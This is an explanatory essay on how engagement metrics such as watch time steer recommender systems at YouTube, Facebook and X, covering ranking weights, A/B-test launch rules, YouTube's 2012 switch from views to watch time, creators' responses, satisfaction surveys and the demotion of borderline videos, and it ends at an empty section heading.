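# How engagement metrics in recommender systems set the direction of YouTube, Facebook and other platforms

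## How a ranking system turns a metric into a platform's direction

A ranking system, or recommender, is the software that chooses and orders the items each user of an online platform sees. YouTube uses one to suggest videos, Facebook and Instagram use them to order their feeds, and X uses one for its "For You" tab. Human editors could not do this sorting at Facebook's scale. Facebook has more than two billion users, and most of them have more posts waiting than they could browse in one session, as Meta explains in *Ranking and Content*, its public description of the feed.

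A ranking system needs a measure to rank by, and companies have mostly chosen engagement, which is recorded user behaviour such as clicks, viewing time, likes, comments and shares. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy (2025), writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argue that companies tune their feeds to session length, engagement and return visits because those numbers represent the attention they sell to advertisers. Engagement is also easy to collect, since platforms can record clicks and viewing time automatically, while few users stop to rate what they have seen.

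Leaders then pick one such number, or a weighted mix, as the target metric and tell their teams to raise it. YouTube changed its target metric from views to watch time in 2012, and Facebook changed its own in 2018 to reward "meaningful social interactions". The material on both platforms changed afterwards. It is hard to say how much of that change came from the metric, and how much from leaders, users and rivals, without knowing how the ranking system works.

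### From candidates to an ordered feed

A ranking system begins by gathering candidates. Facebook collects every new or newly active post that the user could see from friends and followed accounts. According to X's guide to its 2026 code, X gathers posts from accounts the user follows and posts found by searching the whole platform. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, note that the largest catalogues had reached hundreds of millions of items by the 2010s, too many for one model to evaluate at every request. So a fast, rough search cuts the catalogue down, and a slower, better method ranks what remains.

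For each candidate, the slower model estimates how likely the user is to click, like, comment and so on, using logs of what users did before. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the classic method, which represents each user and each item by a list of numbers, typically 20 to 100 of them, then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. If the lists had only two numbers, and one happened to track horror and the other romance, a user at (0.9, 0.1) and a film at (0.8, 0.2) would give 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, while the same user and a film at (0.1, 0.9) would give 0.18. The training procedure finds whatever numbers best fit the logs, without anyone labeling the entries "horror" or "romance". Newer systems use neural networks and add details such as the time of day or the device, but they still estimate how a user will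 respond.

The last step turns several predictions into one score:

score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₖ × pₖ)

Each p is the predicted probability that the user takes a certain action. Each w is a ranking weight, which sets how much that action adds to the score. The system shows the items with the highest scores first. Facebook's engineers have published a formula like this without the values of the weights, and the trade site Social Media Today reproduced it. Twitter, now X, published the values of its weights in 2023. In *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called that a first for a major social media platform.

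Suppose post A is a photo of a friend's new kitchen and post B is a complaint about parking. Post A will probably get more likes, but post B will probably get more comments.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score with both weights at 1 | Score with comments at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Post B | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 1.30 |

With equal weights, A ranks higher. With a comment weight of 15, B scores more than twice as high as A, and it overtakes A once the comment weight passes about 3.3. No one decided whether posts about kitchens or parking should rank higher. The engineer who raised the weight may never have seen either post, but the change affects every feed where a post that draws likes competes with one that draws comments.

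Weights can also be negative. X's system predicts whether a user will like a post and whether they will block, mute or report the account that posted it. Predictions of blocks, mutes and reports lower the post's score, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops*. If post B had a 0.01 chance of drawing a report and post A had none, a weight of −100 on reports would cut B's score from 1.30 to 0.30 and put A back on top. A weighted sum can therefore penalize harm if the company records some action that indicates it. The sum doesn't include a user's regret the next morning over an evening of scrolling, because the user presses no button to record it.

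Gamba and colleagues call the choice of a platform's recommendation objective "a political choice embedded in a loss function", the loss function being the quantity that training minimizes. They are right about where the choice is made, although "political" is a strong word for a number in a configuration file. A few people set a handful of values, and these affect billions of feeds in which none of those people took any interest.

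### Tests and launch rules

Engineers usually decide whether to change the ranking by running an A/B test. Software randomly assigns users to the existing version or the changed one, and the company compares the two groups' metrics. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be explained by chance must come from the change. In *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on online experiments, Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) report that the big internet companies each run thousands to tens of thousands of these tests a year. Outsiders don't see the results. Narayanan read Twitter's published code and repeatedly ran into questions about its effects that only Twitter could answer, and only if it had run the relevant test.

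A company also needs a launch rule, the standard that a tested change must meet before it goes to all users. The simplest rule is to launch if the target metric rises and no protected metric falls. Kohavi and colleagues call the protected metrics guardrails and give software crashes as an example. They recommend a single target metric that everyone agrees on beforehand. It must move within a week or two and also predict what the company wants over years. They point out that profit is unsuitable because a company can increase it this quarter by raising prices, which harms the business later. Minutes watched and comments written certainly move within two weeks. When leaders pick one of these as the target, they are judging that it predicts something worth having over five years, which a two-week test cannot check.

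Letting test results decide what launches shifts authority away from a company's senior people, mostly because people are bad at guessing which ideas will work. Only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve, and on heavily tuned products such as Bing and Google the rate for some measures was 10 to 20 percent. At Amazon, a senior vice-president forbade Greg Linden to continue with a prototype that recommended products based on a shopper's cart. Linden tested it anyway, and it won by so wide a margin that Amazon launched it in a hurry. *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale* (2013), a paper by Microsoft engineers, describes the reverse at Bing, which held back features that had initially excited important people when the tests came out negative.

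Leaders can still overrule a test result. Bing's advertising team has knowingly shipped monthly bundles of changes that lowered revenue, because of legal requirements or a shortage of space on the page. But someone has to argue for each exception and take responsibility for it, while a change that raises the metric is approved under the rule.

### How small launches add up

Most successful changes produce tiny gains. Kohavi and colleagues put the usual gain at between 0.1 and 2 percent, and less when a change affects only some users. For example, a 5 percent improvement for a tenth of users is about 0.5 percent overall. But the gains compound, so two hundred changes that each raise the target metric by 0.2 percent together raise it by about 49 percent (1.002²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.49).

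Engineers at YouTube looked for changes that would raise watch time by as little as 0.2 percent, according to Cristos Goodrow, who ran search and recommendations there. He recalls in Doerr's *Measure What Matters* (2018), a book on corporate goal-setting, that they found around 150 in 2016 alone. If each added 0.2 percent and their effects did not overlap, the gains would compound to about 35 percent in one year.

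The assumption of no overlap is generous. Two changes may do the same job, so the second adds little once the first is in place, and among thousands of trials some will appear to succeed by luck. Bing's relevance team guards against luck by rerunning each successful idea and counting only the second result, though it still adds those results together as if they were independent. The team has several hundred people and aims to raise one metric by 2 percent a year. Search quality and minutes of video are different measures, but the contrast is a good reason not to treat 49 percent as a forecast for a mature product.

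The direction of these launches matters more than their total. They all passed the same rule, so they push the platform in the same direction, and their side effects may share a direction too. Suppose each of the 200 changes also lowers users' own opinion of what they watched by 0.05 percent. Few tests could detect so small a drop, even at a company that thought to measure it. After 200 launches, users' opinion would be close to 10 percent lower without anyone having approved that loss.

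Kohavi and colleagues compare the process to climbing a hill whose shape depends on the choice of metric, with tests finding the next step up. They see this as an advantage because a well-chosen metric makes a company's strategy explicit and keeps what it ships in line with that strategy. If the metric doesn't match the strategy, the company still launches the changes that improve the metric. Kohavi and colleagues concede that companies misuse experiments when they choose the metric badly, and they describe click-through rate, the share of people shown an item who click on it, as too easy to game.

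### What producers learn

An ordinary A/B test of a ranking change doesn't measure how producers (video creators, publishers, political parties and anyone else who posts for an audience) respond to it. Both groups of users draw on the same stock of posts, and producers mostly don't know that a test is running, so the test measures only the effect of reordering existing material. Once the change reaches everyone, producers see their own numbers move and change what they post. Kohavi and colleagues warn more generally that a small trial in a two-sided market may not affect the market at all, just as slightly warming a very cold room does nothing visible to an ice cube until the temperature passes the melting point. They suggest longer and larger trials, across a whole country if necessary.

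In the example of the kitchen and the parking complaint, complaints reach more people when comments have a weight of 15. A local page that posts both will notice and post more complaints. Another page that posts only kitchens loses readers, so the complainers' share of what people see grows even if no producer changes what it posts. After some months, the system has more complaints among its candidate posts than it had when the engineers ran their test. A user who then switches to a chronological feed, which lists posts from followed accounts in order of time, avoids the weights but still sees what those accounts have learned to post.

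De Pasquale and colleagues describe users, the ranking system and creators as three linked parts, each responding to the others' output. Engagement raises an item's rank, a higher rank brings more exposure, and exposure brings more engagement, which the system then learns from. An early lead therefore tends to grow, which is also why people pay click farms to fake one. Creators, they write, shift toward formats known to draw engagement, such as emotionally charged or sensational ones. Their tutorial uses equations to show how such a loop can magnify small differences, and other researchers have studied this problem in formal models of producers' incentives. How strongly the loop ran on YouTube or Facebook has to be judged from the record of those companies.

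Producers don't have to work all this out from their own statistics, because platforms tell them. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), YouTube told creators that changes to its suggestions had led to less clicking and more watching, and advised them to make videos that people want to watch. The post also discussed tactics that creators had shared with the company, so they were evidently already studying the system. Narayanan, in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), treats social media platforms as complex systems because so many parties are adjusting to one another. Nobody can predict the behaviour of such a system from its parts alone.

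### Deliberate and emergent strategy

Whether a platform that changes in this way has followed a strategy depends on what "strategy" means. In *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, the management scholars Mintzberg and Waters (1985) define a deliberate strategy as a direction that leaders intended and then carried out. An emergent strategy is a pattern that forms from many separate decisions without anyone having intended it. Mintzberg's *Learning Strategy* compares emergent strategies to weeds that come up in a garden without cultivation. Mintzberg and Waters placed real strategies on a continuum from deliberate to emergent. In one type, the umbrella strategy, leaders set bounds and leave other people to find out what to do within them, which fits a target metric rather well.

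To place a platform on that continuum, we need to know what its leaders said they wanted, which metric they set, what then changed on the platform, and what the leaders did when they saw the change. If the stated aim, the metric and the result all agree, the direction was probably deliberate. If the result surprised the leaders and they reversed it, the ranking system and the producers had moved the platform in a direction its leaders did not intend. The most common case may be in between, where leaders did not foresee the result but chose to accept it once they knew, keeping the metric because it was still rising.

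A memo written before a launch is evidence of what leaders intended, but a later speech or memoir may only show how they came to explain the outcome. Goodrow's account of YouTube's pursuit of watch time quotes an email from September 2011, but he told the story around it after the company had reached its goal.

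## YouTube's change from counting views to counting watch time, 2011 to 2016

In August 2011, a month before Goodrow sent his email, YouTube had given clicks more weight in choosing the suggested videos that appear beside the one playing. An employee explained the change to creators in a forum post, which the blog Will Video for Food reproduced. The new ranking favoured videos with high "user engagement", which YouTube measured primarily by click-through rate, with viewing time among the lesser signals. Some creators had lost much of their traffic, and the employee replied that YouTube had investigated their cases and stood by the lower rankings. The blog told its readers to sex up their thumbnails, the still images that represent videos in a list.

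Views went up a lot that year. Goodrow told Tandon, a reporter for Businessworld, that his team was very happy about the increase until they looked at what individual viewers had done. One viewer had searched for a boxing match and clicked on four videos before reaching the fight. The thumbnails suggested a fight, but the videos showed someone talking about one, and the viewer gave up on them within a minute or so. The ranking system logged five views. Without the misleading videos, it would have logged one. Goodrow compared the system, which used machine learning, to a rocket booster that would carry the product very fast in whatever direction the team pointed it.

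In 2011, YouTube encouraged users to answer videos with videos of their own, and it displayed these responses prominently next to popular clips. *Is the YouTube Animation Algorithm-Friendly?* (Ribes, 2020) recounts how, from November, a few women whom other users called "Reply Girls" posted about five short responses a day, with thumbnails that showed their cleavage. Viewers left early, pressed "dislike" and wrote angry comments. The ranking system treated the visits and the angry comments as signs of interest, so the protests pushed the videos higher, and YouTube paid the women for the views. YouTube labelled their videos as spam in February 2012 and changed its metric the next month. Goodrow had proposed that change two months before the Reply Girls appeared, so they can only have made his case easier, though Ribes presents the change as a response to them.

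### The case for watch time

The subject line of Goodrow's email was "Watch time, and only watch time". Susan Wojcicki, who became YouTube's chief executive in 2014, and Goodrow list the objections in *Stretch*, the chapter on YouTube in Doerr's book. Google's search engine aimed to send people to their destination as fast as possible, so a plan to keep them on YouTube seemed heretical to many at the company. Views, the number that creators tracked, would fall. YouTube would also lose money at first, because it showed adverts only before videos, and people who started fewer videos would see fewer adverts.

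Goodrow answered with the example of a user who asks YouTube how to tie a bow tie. One video teaches it clearly in a minute. Another lasts ten minutes and is full of jokes, but may not teach the viewer to tie one. Colleagues from Google Search wanted to rank the short video first. Goodrow preferred the long one because he saw YouTube's job as keeping people "engaged and hanging out with us". Anyone who only wanted to learn the knot could still pick the short video. He argued that viewers are happier "by definition" when they watch seven minutes of a ten-minute video, or even two, than when they watch all of a one-minute video.

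Goodrow had a strong case against counting views. A viewer sees the title and thumbnail before clicking, but not the video, so a click records only what the viewer expected to get. How long they stay is some evidence of what they actually got. But it doesn't follow that people who watch longer are happier. Someone seven minutes into the funny video may be enjoying it or may still be waiting to see how to tie the knot, and the recorded watch time is the same. Goodrow's email had said that watch time should rise "all other things being equal", but in the bow-tie example they are not equal, since only the short video reliably answers the question.

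YouTube's leaders also had a commercial reason to accept the early loss. The longer someone watched, the more chances YouTube would have to show adverts, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), which drew on an interview with Goodrow. The leaders therefore believed that what was good for viewers would also be good for revenue in the long run.

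### The switch of March 2012

Goodrow needed six months to win the argument for watch time. In *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, YouTube told creators that ranking by clicks was like recommending a television show because many people had flipped past it while channel surfing. The new ranking would still use clicks but give more weight to time watched. It went live on 15 March 2012, and views fell by about 20 percent in a day.

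Goodrow told Business Insider that he swung between pride and panic until the data showed that as many people were visiting as before and watch time was rising. Views were bound to fall if the change worked, because a viewer who finds the boxing match at once clicks fewer times. ClickZ's *YouTube is "on pace to eclipse TV" thanks to savvy algorithm use* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that put the drop at nearly 20 percent and attributed part of it to people watching each video for longer. According to the same report, some executives and video creators objected.

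Creators had the most to lose, because YouTube paid them a share of advertising revenue. One told Goodrow that he had quit his job to make videos and could no longer pay his mortgage. Goodrow felt sorry for him but thought his videos were misleading. A YouTube spokeswoman told Digital Trends that partners who complained of lost views were sometimes, but "not always", gaming the system. A creator of honest one-minute jokes could lose views too. In August 2011 YouTube had told one set of creators that their videos had fallen because they weren't engaging enough. Seven months later, after changing what it meant by "engaging", it gave another set much the same explanation.

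About a week after the announcement, YouTube's *Analytics Engagement Report Available for Download* (2012) offered partners their estimated total watch time, by video and by channel. Some creators were cutting their videos so that viewers would watch a larger share of them, while others were padding them to collect more minutes. YouTube then advised against both, since it was optimizing for how much a video added to the whole viewing session. The spokeswoman told Digital Trends that five two-minute clips in a row would count for as much as one ten-minute video. In October, YouTube began to rank its search results by watch time too.

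### One billion hours a day

In November 2012, at a leadership meeting in Los Angeles, Shishir Mehrotra, who ran the technical side of YouTube, announced a goal of one billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. The leaders had settled on 2016 just before he went on stage, because they thought 2015 was too soon and 2017 sounded odd. Optimistic forecasts at the time put viewing at 400 million hours a day by the end of 2016, according to MediaPost's *YouTube Serves Up A Billion Hours Of Video A Day*. Mehrotra made the goal less frightening by pointing out that a billion hours was under 20 percent of the time the world spent watching television each day.

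YouTube's leaders described the goal as a tenfold increase. *People Are Watching 100 Million Hours of YouTube Daily on Their TVs* (Price, 2017) also gives 100 million hours a day as the 2012 figure. But in August 2012 YouTube reported more than four billion hours a month, or over 130 million a day, so the real multiple was probably closer to seven or eight.

The billion-hour goal headed YouTube's annual plans from 2013 to 2016. The plans set narrower targets under it, such as growth from search and from television sets, and more hours of video-game content. At weekly meetings, staff reviewed a list with Goodrow's name next to the billion hours and a green, yellow or red bar for progress. He had told Mehrotra that he would resign from Google if YouTube missed the deadline. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube used such metrics to guide most business and technical decisions, including how it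 paid staff. Wojcicki recalls that when she arrived the goal was "a religion at YouTube, to the exclusion of nearly all else".

The switch to watch time also changed how teams launched products. According to a chapter by Wojcicki and Goodrow, YouTube "never did anything without measuring impact on watch time". If a change might lower watch time, its backers had to estimate the loss and get agreement before launching it. The chapter mentions no such requirement for changes that raised watch time.

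YouTube did make some exceptions to maximizing watch time. It stopped recommending tabloid-style videos such as "World's Worst Parents", whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on a stove. After three weeks the policy had lowered watch time by half a percent, more than twice the 0.2 percent gains that engineers sought. YouTube's leaders kept it anyway, and after three months watch time in the affected group had more than recovered. Dropping the policy after three weeks would have been a mistake even if watch time were the only goal.

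When Wojcicki took over in February 2014, YouTube was behind schedule on its goal of a tenfold rise in watch time in four years, which required growth of about 78 percent a year. Google's server group wanted to take back some of the capacity YouTube had reserved for the increase, and she put them off for three months until the numbers improved. Goodrow believes YouTube would have missed the deadline if she had dropped the goal, which her predecessor had set, or added others of equal rank.

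Total watch time is the number of daily viewers multiplied by the average time each of them watches. Wojcicki thought there was more room to grow by finding new viewers than by "getting teenage boys to watch twice as much YouTube". The figures Goodrow gave Tandon suggest she was right. Over about a year, daily viewers had risen by 40 percent and hours watched by 60 percent, so the average viewer was watching only about 14 percent longer (1.6 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.14). Better recommendations may have brought some of the new viewers back each day, but YouTube also had advantages unrelated to its ranking. As MediaPost points out, Google placed YouTube videos in search results and installed the YouTube app on Android phones.

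An unnamed source told Business Insider that viewing had passed 500 million hours a day by July 2015. A year later, viewing was still growing too slowly to meet the goal, and Goodrow asked his team to consider reordering its projects to speed up growth. One Monday in the autumn of 2016, after people had returned from their summer holidays, he checked the graph and saw that daily viewing had passed a billion hours over the weekend, ahead of the deadline. Goodrow announced this publicly early the next year in *You know what's cool?*, which presented the hours as a measure of people's enjoyment.

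### How a model learns expected watch time

YouTube has not published the formula it used in 2012. By 2016 its engineers had rebuilt the recommender with deep neural networks. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes the new system. The network that ranks candidate videos learns to favour watch time through a modified form of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks.

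Logistic regression estimates a probability p by way of the odds, p / (1 − p). Suppose YouTube shows a video N times and k of those showings, or impressions, lead to a click. Training looks for the p that makes this quantity as large as possible:

k × log(p) + (N − k) × log(1 − p)

The maximum is where p / (1 − p) = k / (N − k), the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions without a click. Ranking by these odds gives the same order as ranking by click-through rate.

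To get watch time instead, the engineers weighted each clicked impression by the time the user then spent watching. Impressions without a click kept a weight of 1. If T is the total time watched across all k clicks, training now maximizes

T × log(p) + (N − k) × log(1 − p)

and the odds become T / (N − k). In this version p is no longer the probability of a click, and only the odds have a useful meaning. Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, show what it is. Dividing the top and bottom by N gives

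odds = (T / N) / (1 − k / N) = expected watch time per impression / (1 − click rate)

When few impressions lead to clicks, the denominator is close to 1, so the odds are close to the expected watch time. Zhan and colleagues put YouTube's click rate at around 1 percent, so the error is also about 1 percent.

Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. Video A gets 20 clicks, and people watch for five minutes on average. Video B has a more exciting thumbnail and gets 80 clicks, but people leave after half a minute.

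| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 20 | 80 |
| Average minutes per click | 5 | 0.5 |
| Total minutes watched | 100 | 40 |
| Odds without time weights | 20 / 980 = 0.020 | 80 / 920 = 0.087 |
| Odds with time weights | 100 / 980 = 0.102 | 40 / 920 = 0.043 |
| True minutes per impression | 0.100 | 0.040 |

B gets many more views than A, but A gets more watch time, 100 minutes to 40. The weighted odds overstate A's watch time by 2 percent and B's by almost 9 percent, because B has a higher click rate. This slightly favours videos that get many clicks, but the effect here is far too small to change the ranking.

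Clicks still matter in this formula, because expected watch time is the click rate multiplied by the average time per click. If a new thumbnail doubles A's clicks and the extra viewers stay just as long, A's score doubles. Watch-time ranking penalizes a thumbnail only if it brings in people who soon leave. The role of clicks in the formula may help to explain why Wilson, in *Clickbait Works!*, found that click-through rate was by far the best predictor of how many views a new video would get from recommendations, using data that YouTube gave creators from 2018.

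The formula also favors longer videos. Someone who loves a one-minute video can spend at most a minute on each viewing, while a mildly interesting half-hour video can collect five. Zhan and colleagues studied this on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. In more than 20 billion viewing records, longer videos got more watch time, and over 11 months the app's recommendations shifted steadily toward them. The researchers regard part of this shift as an error, in which the system learns to favor length itself over the viewer's interest. To correct it, they compared how well each video held viewers only with other videos of similar length. Kuaishou adopted this method and found that it predicted watch time more accurately.

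There are no comparable figures for YouTube, but its use of whole sessions could have reduced the bias toward long videos. A YouTube guide for creators, reproduced by Cartoon Brew, compares two videos that people watch for almost the same time. Viewers of a six-minute video watch 3.3 minutes of it and 20 minutes in total during the session. Viewers of a three-minute video watch all of it but leave after ten minutes in total. The six-minute video does better because its viewers have longer sessions. A short video could therefore do well if it led people to watch more, but its creator had little control over what they watched next.

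### What creators made

Ribes measured how animation channels responded, using data on 3,376 videos that 25 of them posted between 2006 and 2018. The average video length rose from 45 seconds in 2010 to three minutes in 2012 and just under ten minutes in 2018. The first videos longer than ten minutes appeared in 2012, and the first longer than half an hour in 2015. Output also grew, from 28 videos by three channels in 2011 to 229 by seven channels in 2012 and a total of 768 in 2018.

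Animation takes a long time to make, so these channels had to find quicker ways to fill the time. Some simplified their characters, used flat colours and removed the backgrounds. Others made "machinima", which uses a video game such as Minecraft to generate the pictures, or had a cartoon character tell a story from the animator's life. Many posted videos with hardly any animation, such as drawing lessons, answers to viewers' questions and product reviews. In 2016 gaming was the largest category in the sample, and its videos were the longest on average.

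However, Ribes chose his channels from a 2019 list of popular animators, so the sample leaves out animators who had given up by then. The averages for the early years come from only a handful of channels. If newcomers made long videos from the start, the average would rise even if no established animator made longer videos. Without a comparison group, the figures can't show what would have happened under the old metric. Faster software, for example, would also have let animators make longer videos.

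Animators' accounts from the time support his reading, though. Cartoon Brew reported that Ross O'Donovan, an Australian animator, complained that YouTube now favoured minutes watched and frequent uploads. Simon's Cat, one of the most successful independent animation channels, had produced about 70 minutes of video in six years. O'Donovan also belonged to Game Grumps, a channel whose hosts talk while playing video games, which put out 30 minutes a day. He said YouTube had "unintentionally" given that kind of video an advantage.

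Channels that could post long videos every day gained elsewhere on YouTube too. Tubefilter's *The YouTube Shorts algorithm appears to have changed to prioritize newer uploads* says that gamers such as PewDiePie got ahead in those years, but that the ranking generally seemed to favour media companies, which had the staff to post that often. This is a trade publication's impression, not a measurement, but it fits the incentives, because a creator can raise watch time by making more videos as well as better ones, and a company can hire people to make more.

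### The effect of advertising rules

Longer videos also brought in more money from adverts, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the ranking. YouTube allowed only one advert break in videos shorter than ten minutes, but creators could add as many as they liked to videos of ten minutes or more. Many creators didn't know this until November 2015, when a new YouTube tool made the option visible to everyone. Kerkhof (2021) used that date in *Advertising and Content Differentiation* to study how creators respond to advertising.

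She collected data on 15,877 German channels and their 1.35 million videos from 2013 to early 2017, and kept only channels whose typical video had been shorter than ten minutes. Before November 2015, the number of videos did not jump at the ten-minute mark. Afterwards, videos just over ten minutes became noticeably more common among channels that ran adverts, but not among channels without them. The increase was larger for creators whose videos had already been close to ten minutes, who needed to add the least time to reach the mark.

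Watch-time ranking can't explain that pattern, because it had been in place since 2012, gave no special credit for the tenth minute, and applied to channels with and without adverts. About a quarter of the advertising channels that Kerkhof compared raised the share of their videos lasting between ten and fourteen minutes by at least five percentage points.

The rule also affected what videos were about. Kerkhof found that being able to add more advertising breaks made creators about 20 percentage points less likely to use the keywords that drew the most views in their category. She suggests that creators who show more adverts risk losing viewers to similar channels with fewer breaks, and can reduce that risk by choosing subjects few others cover. The rule therefore seems to have made these channels more varied in subject, although it drew their videos toward the same length.

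According to Ribes, from 2014 YouTube shared advertising revenue only on videos longer than a minute. In his sample, shorter videos fell from 13.5 percent of uploads in 2014 to 3.1 percent in 2018.

The growth in length before November 2015 is therefore better evidence for an effect of ranking than the growth after it, although some creators must have known about the ten-minute rule earlier. After that date, the ranking and advertising incentives are hard to separate, even for the creators. Digiday found media companies that aimed for about ten minutes and put more adverts in the middle of their videos. An executive at one of them, Whistle Sports, said the company wanted watch time because YouTube favoured it. PremiumBeat reported that YouTube later lowered the threshold to eight minutes. YouTube controlled both the ranking and the advertising rules, so its leaders could have changed either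 if they had disliked the longer videos.

### How far the outcome matched the aim

People watched more after the switch, as YouTube's leaders had wanted. The leaders also wanted fewer misleading videos, and Goodrow told Tandon that most of these started to disappear. YouTube published no count, but the claim is plausible because videos that viewers left within seconds counted for little in the new ranking. Views recovered too, and daily views grew along with watch time over the four years.

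The effect on creators was further from what YouTube had promised. In March 2012 YouTube told them it didn't matter whether their videos were "one minute or one hour", but for animators it evidently did. Their losses look unintended, since nothing suggests that anyone at YouTube wanted less animation. The growth of gaming was more deliberate, because leaders had made hours of gaming video one of the targets under the billion-hour goal. Goodrow had also argued openly for ranking a long, entertaining video above a short, useful one, so he can't have been surprised that creators made more long videos.

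It is much harder to say whether viewers were happier. In August 2012 YouTube treated longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they had found, so by that measure they became happier as the hours rose. But watch time was also the target, so its growth could not be used to test whether Goodrow had been right to equate it with happiness. YouTube began adding users' own ratings of their satisfaction to its recommendations in 2015, while it was still working toward its billion-hour goal. Wojcicki later explained that two videos might each hold a viewer for ten minutes, and so have the same watch time, "but which one makes you happier?"

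## How YouTube revised its watch-time target after 2015

YouTube began to survey viewers because watch time did not show which of two ten-minute videos had made a viewer happier. By 2017 it was surveying nearly 10 percent of its users, Arab News reported late that year. One version of the survey asked whether a video from the past week had been "one of the best", "great", "about average", "poor" or "one of the worst". Jim McFadden, an engineer who worked on recommendations, got the idea after watching a graduation speech by the writer David Foster Wallace. He thought it was very good, but nothing in YouTube's data showed how much he had liked it. He also worried that too many people felt they had wasted their evenings on sports highlights and make-up tutorials.

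The ratings seem to have entered the ranking in stages. YouTube had used some since 2015, a spokeswoman later said the company began focusing on satisfaction in 2016, and the feature that McFadden described arrived in January 2017. By then the ranking had more influence over what people watched, with recommendations accounting for 70 percent of watch time in 2017, up from 40 percent in early 2014.

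### How YouTube measures satisfaction

Most viewers never fill in a survey, so YouTube predicts how they would have rated the videos they watched, as Goodrow explained on the company's blog in September 2021. It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, then trains a model on their answers to predict everyone else's. Engineers keep some of the answers out of the training and check the predictions against them. Only time spent on videos with four or five stars counts toward YouTube's "valued watchtime".

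The new measure discounts time that viewers don't value, but it still rises when they watch for longer. Suppose people watch two videos for ten minutes each, and 80 percent of them would give the first video four or five stars but only 40 percent would rate the second that highly. If satisfied and dissatisfied viewers watch for the same length of time, the first video gets eight minutes of valued watch time per viewer and the second gets four. A third video that people watch for 25 minutes, and that only 40 percent would rate that highly, gets ten minutes, more than either of the others.

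Engineers check the model against survey answers they hold back, but those answers all come from people who chose to respond, so engineers can't tell from them whether people who ignore surveys feel differently about what they watch.

Viewers can also be delighted with a false video. Goodrow told reporters in 2017 that he would love the surveys to demote videos denying the moon landing, but "people will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things". If viewers said such a video was among the best they had seen that week, YouTube would recommend it more widely. To prevent that, YouTube needed a judgment of the video that didn't come from its viewers.

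### Warnings that YouTube turned down

Before he left Google in 2016, the privacy engineer Yonatan Zunger proposed that YouTube leave up videos that came close to breaking its rules but stop recommending them. The proposal went to the head of YouTube policy, and YouTube rejected it. Bloomberg reported this in April 2019, in an investigation that the Daily Herald also ran as *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*. Bloomberg's reporters spoke to more than twenty current and recent employees and concluded that leaders had been unable or unwilling to act on warnings for fear of reducing engagement.

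In February 2018 a video that called victims of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, "crisis actors" spread on YouTube's trending page. Policy staff suggested limiting the page's recommendations to vetted news sources, but managers refused. Around the same time an employee grouped videos from the "alt-right", a far-right movement loosely tied to Donald Trump, into an imaginary category. The category ranked with music, sports and gaming in engagement. A person familiar with the executive team did not recall seeing this experiment.

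YouTube's leaders also considered rewarding engagement more directly. Under a plan called Project Bean, YouTube would have paid creators according to how many people watched their videos and for how long, even if no adverts ran. Engineers worked on it for at least a year. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, turned it down in October 2017, partly because he thought it could feed people more of what they already believed, according to two people who knew of the discussion. Another person said the plan would have made payments too complicated.

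YouTube denied that it put engagement above everything else. A spokeswoman told Bloomberg that the company had spent the past two years looking for solutions to its content problems. She said it had made more than 30 policy updates in 2018 and increased the number of people working on such problems across Google to 10,000. She said that extreme content generally "does not perform well on the platform". That may be true even if the employee's count was right, because a small audience that watches for many hours can make a category large even when its average video does badly.

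Most of Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and there is stronger evidence that YouTube refused these proposals than of why it did. Zunger called the decision on his proposal "deeply wrong" but didn't explain why YouTube made it. The person who described the decision about the trending page didn't know the reason for it, and said only that YouTube wanted people to spend more time on news videos. The employees' general account of the company's priorities makes the watch-time goal a likely motive, but no document in the investigation confirms it.

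### The demotion of borderline videos

In January 2019 YouTube announced roughly the change Zunger had proposed. It would reduce recommendations of "borderline content", meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules, and of harmful misinformation such as phony cures for serious illnesses. The change would start in the US and apply to less than 1 percent of the content on YouTube. People could still find the videos by searching, and YouTube could still recommend a channel's videos to its subscribers.

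YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, a post from December 2019, explains how the company identifies these videos. Up to nine outside evaluators judge each video in a sample, and doctors assess specific medical claims. YouTube then trains a model on these judgments and uses it to assess the rest of the videos on the site.

In June 2019 Google's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019) reported that views of such videos from recommendations had fallen by over 50 percent in the US. By December YouTube was reporting a 70 percent fall, but this figure measured watch time instead of views and covered only recommendations to people who did not subscribe to the channel. It compared four weeks in September and October with January, when YouTube first took action.

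The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that viewing kept falling between June and October. The 70 percent figure also leaves out viewers who arrived through search, subscriptions or links from other sites. YouTube itself decided which videos counted as borderline. Goodrow wrote in 2021 that these videos got most of their views from sources other than recommendations to non-subscribers. The demotion therefore affected the viewers YouTube could most easily redirect.

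YouTube's 70 percent cut in recommendations of borderline videos and harmful misinformation probably reduced total watch time only slightly. In December 2019 such videos made up a fraction of 1 percent of US viewing, less than meditation videos. Even if all of that viewing had come from the recommendations that YouTube cut, the share before the cut would have been only a little over 3 percent. Many advertisers avoided these videos, so YouTube missed a chance to earn money whenever people watched them. The cut is weak evidence of how much watch time YouTube's leaders would sacrifice, because the viewing they gave up was small, brought in little revenue and drew a great deal of criticism.

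### Quality watch time

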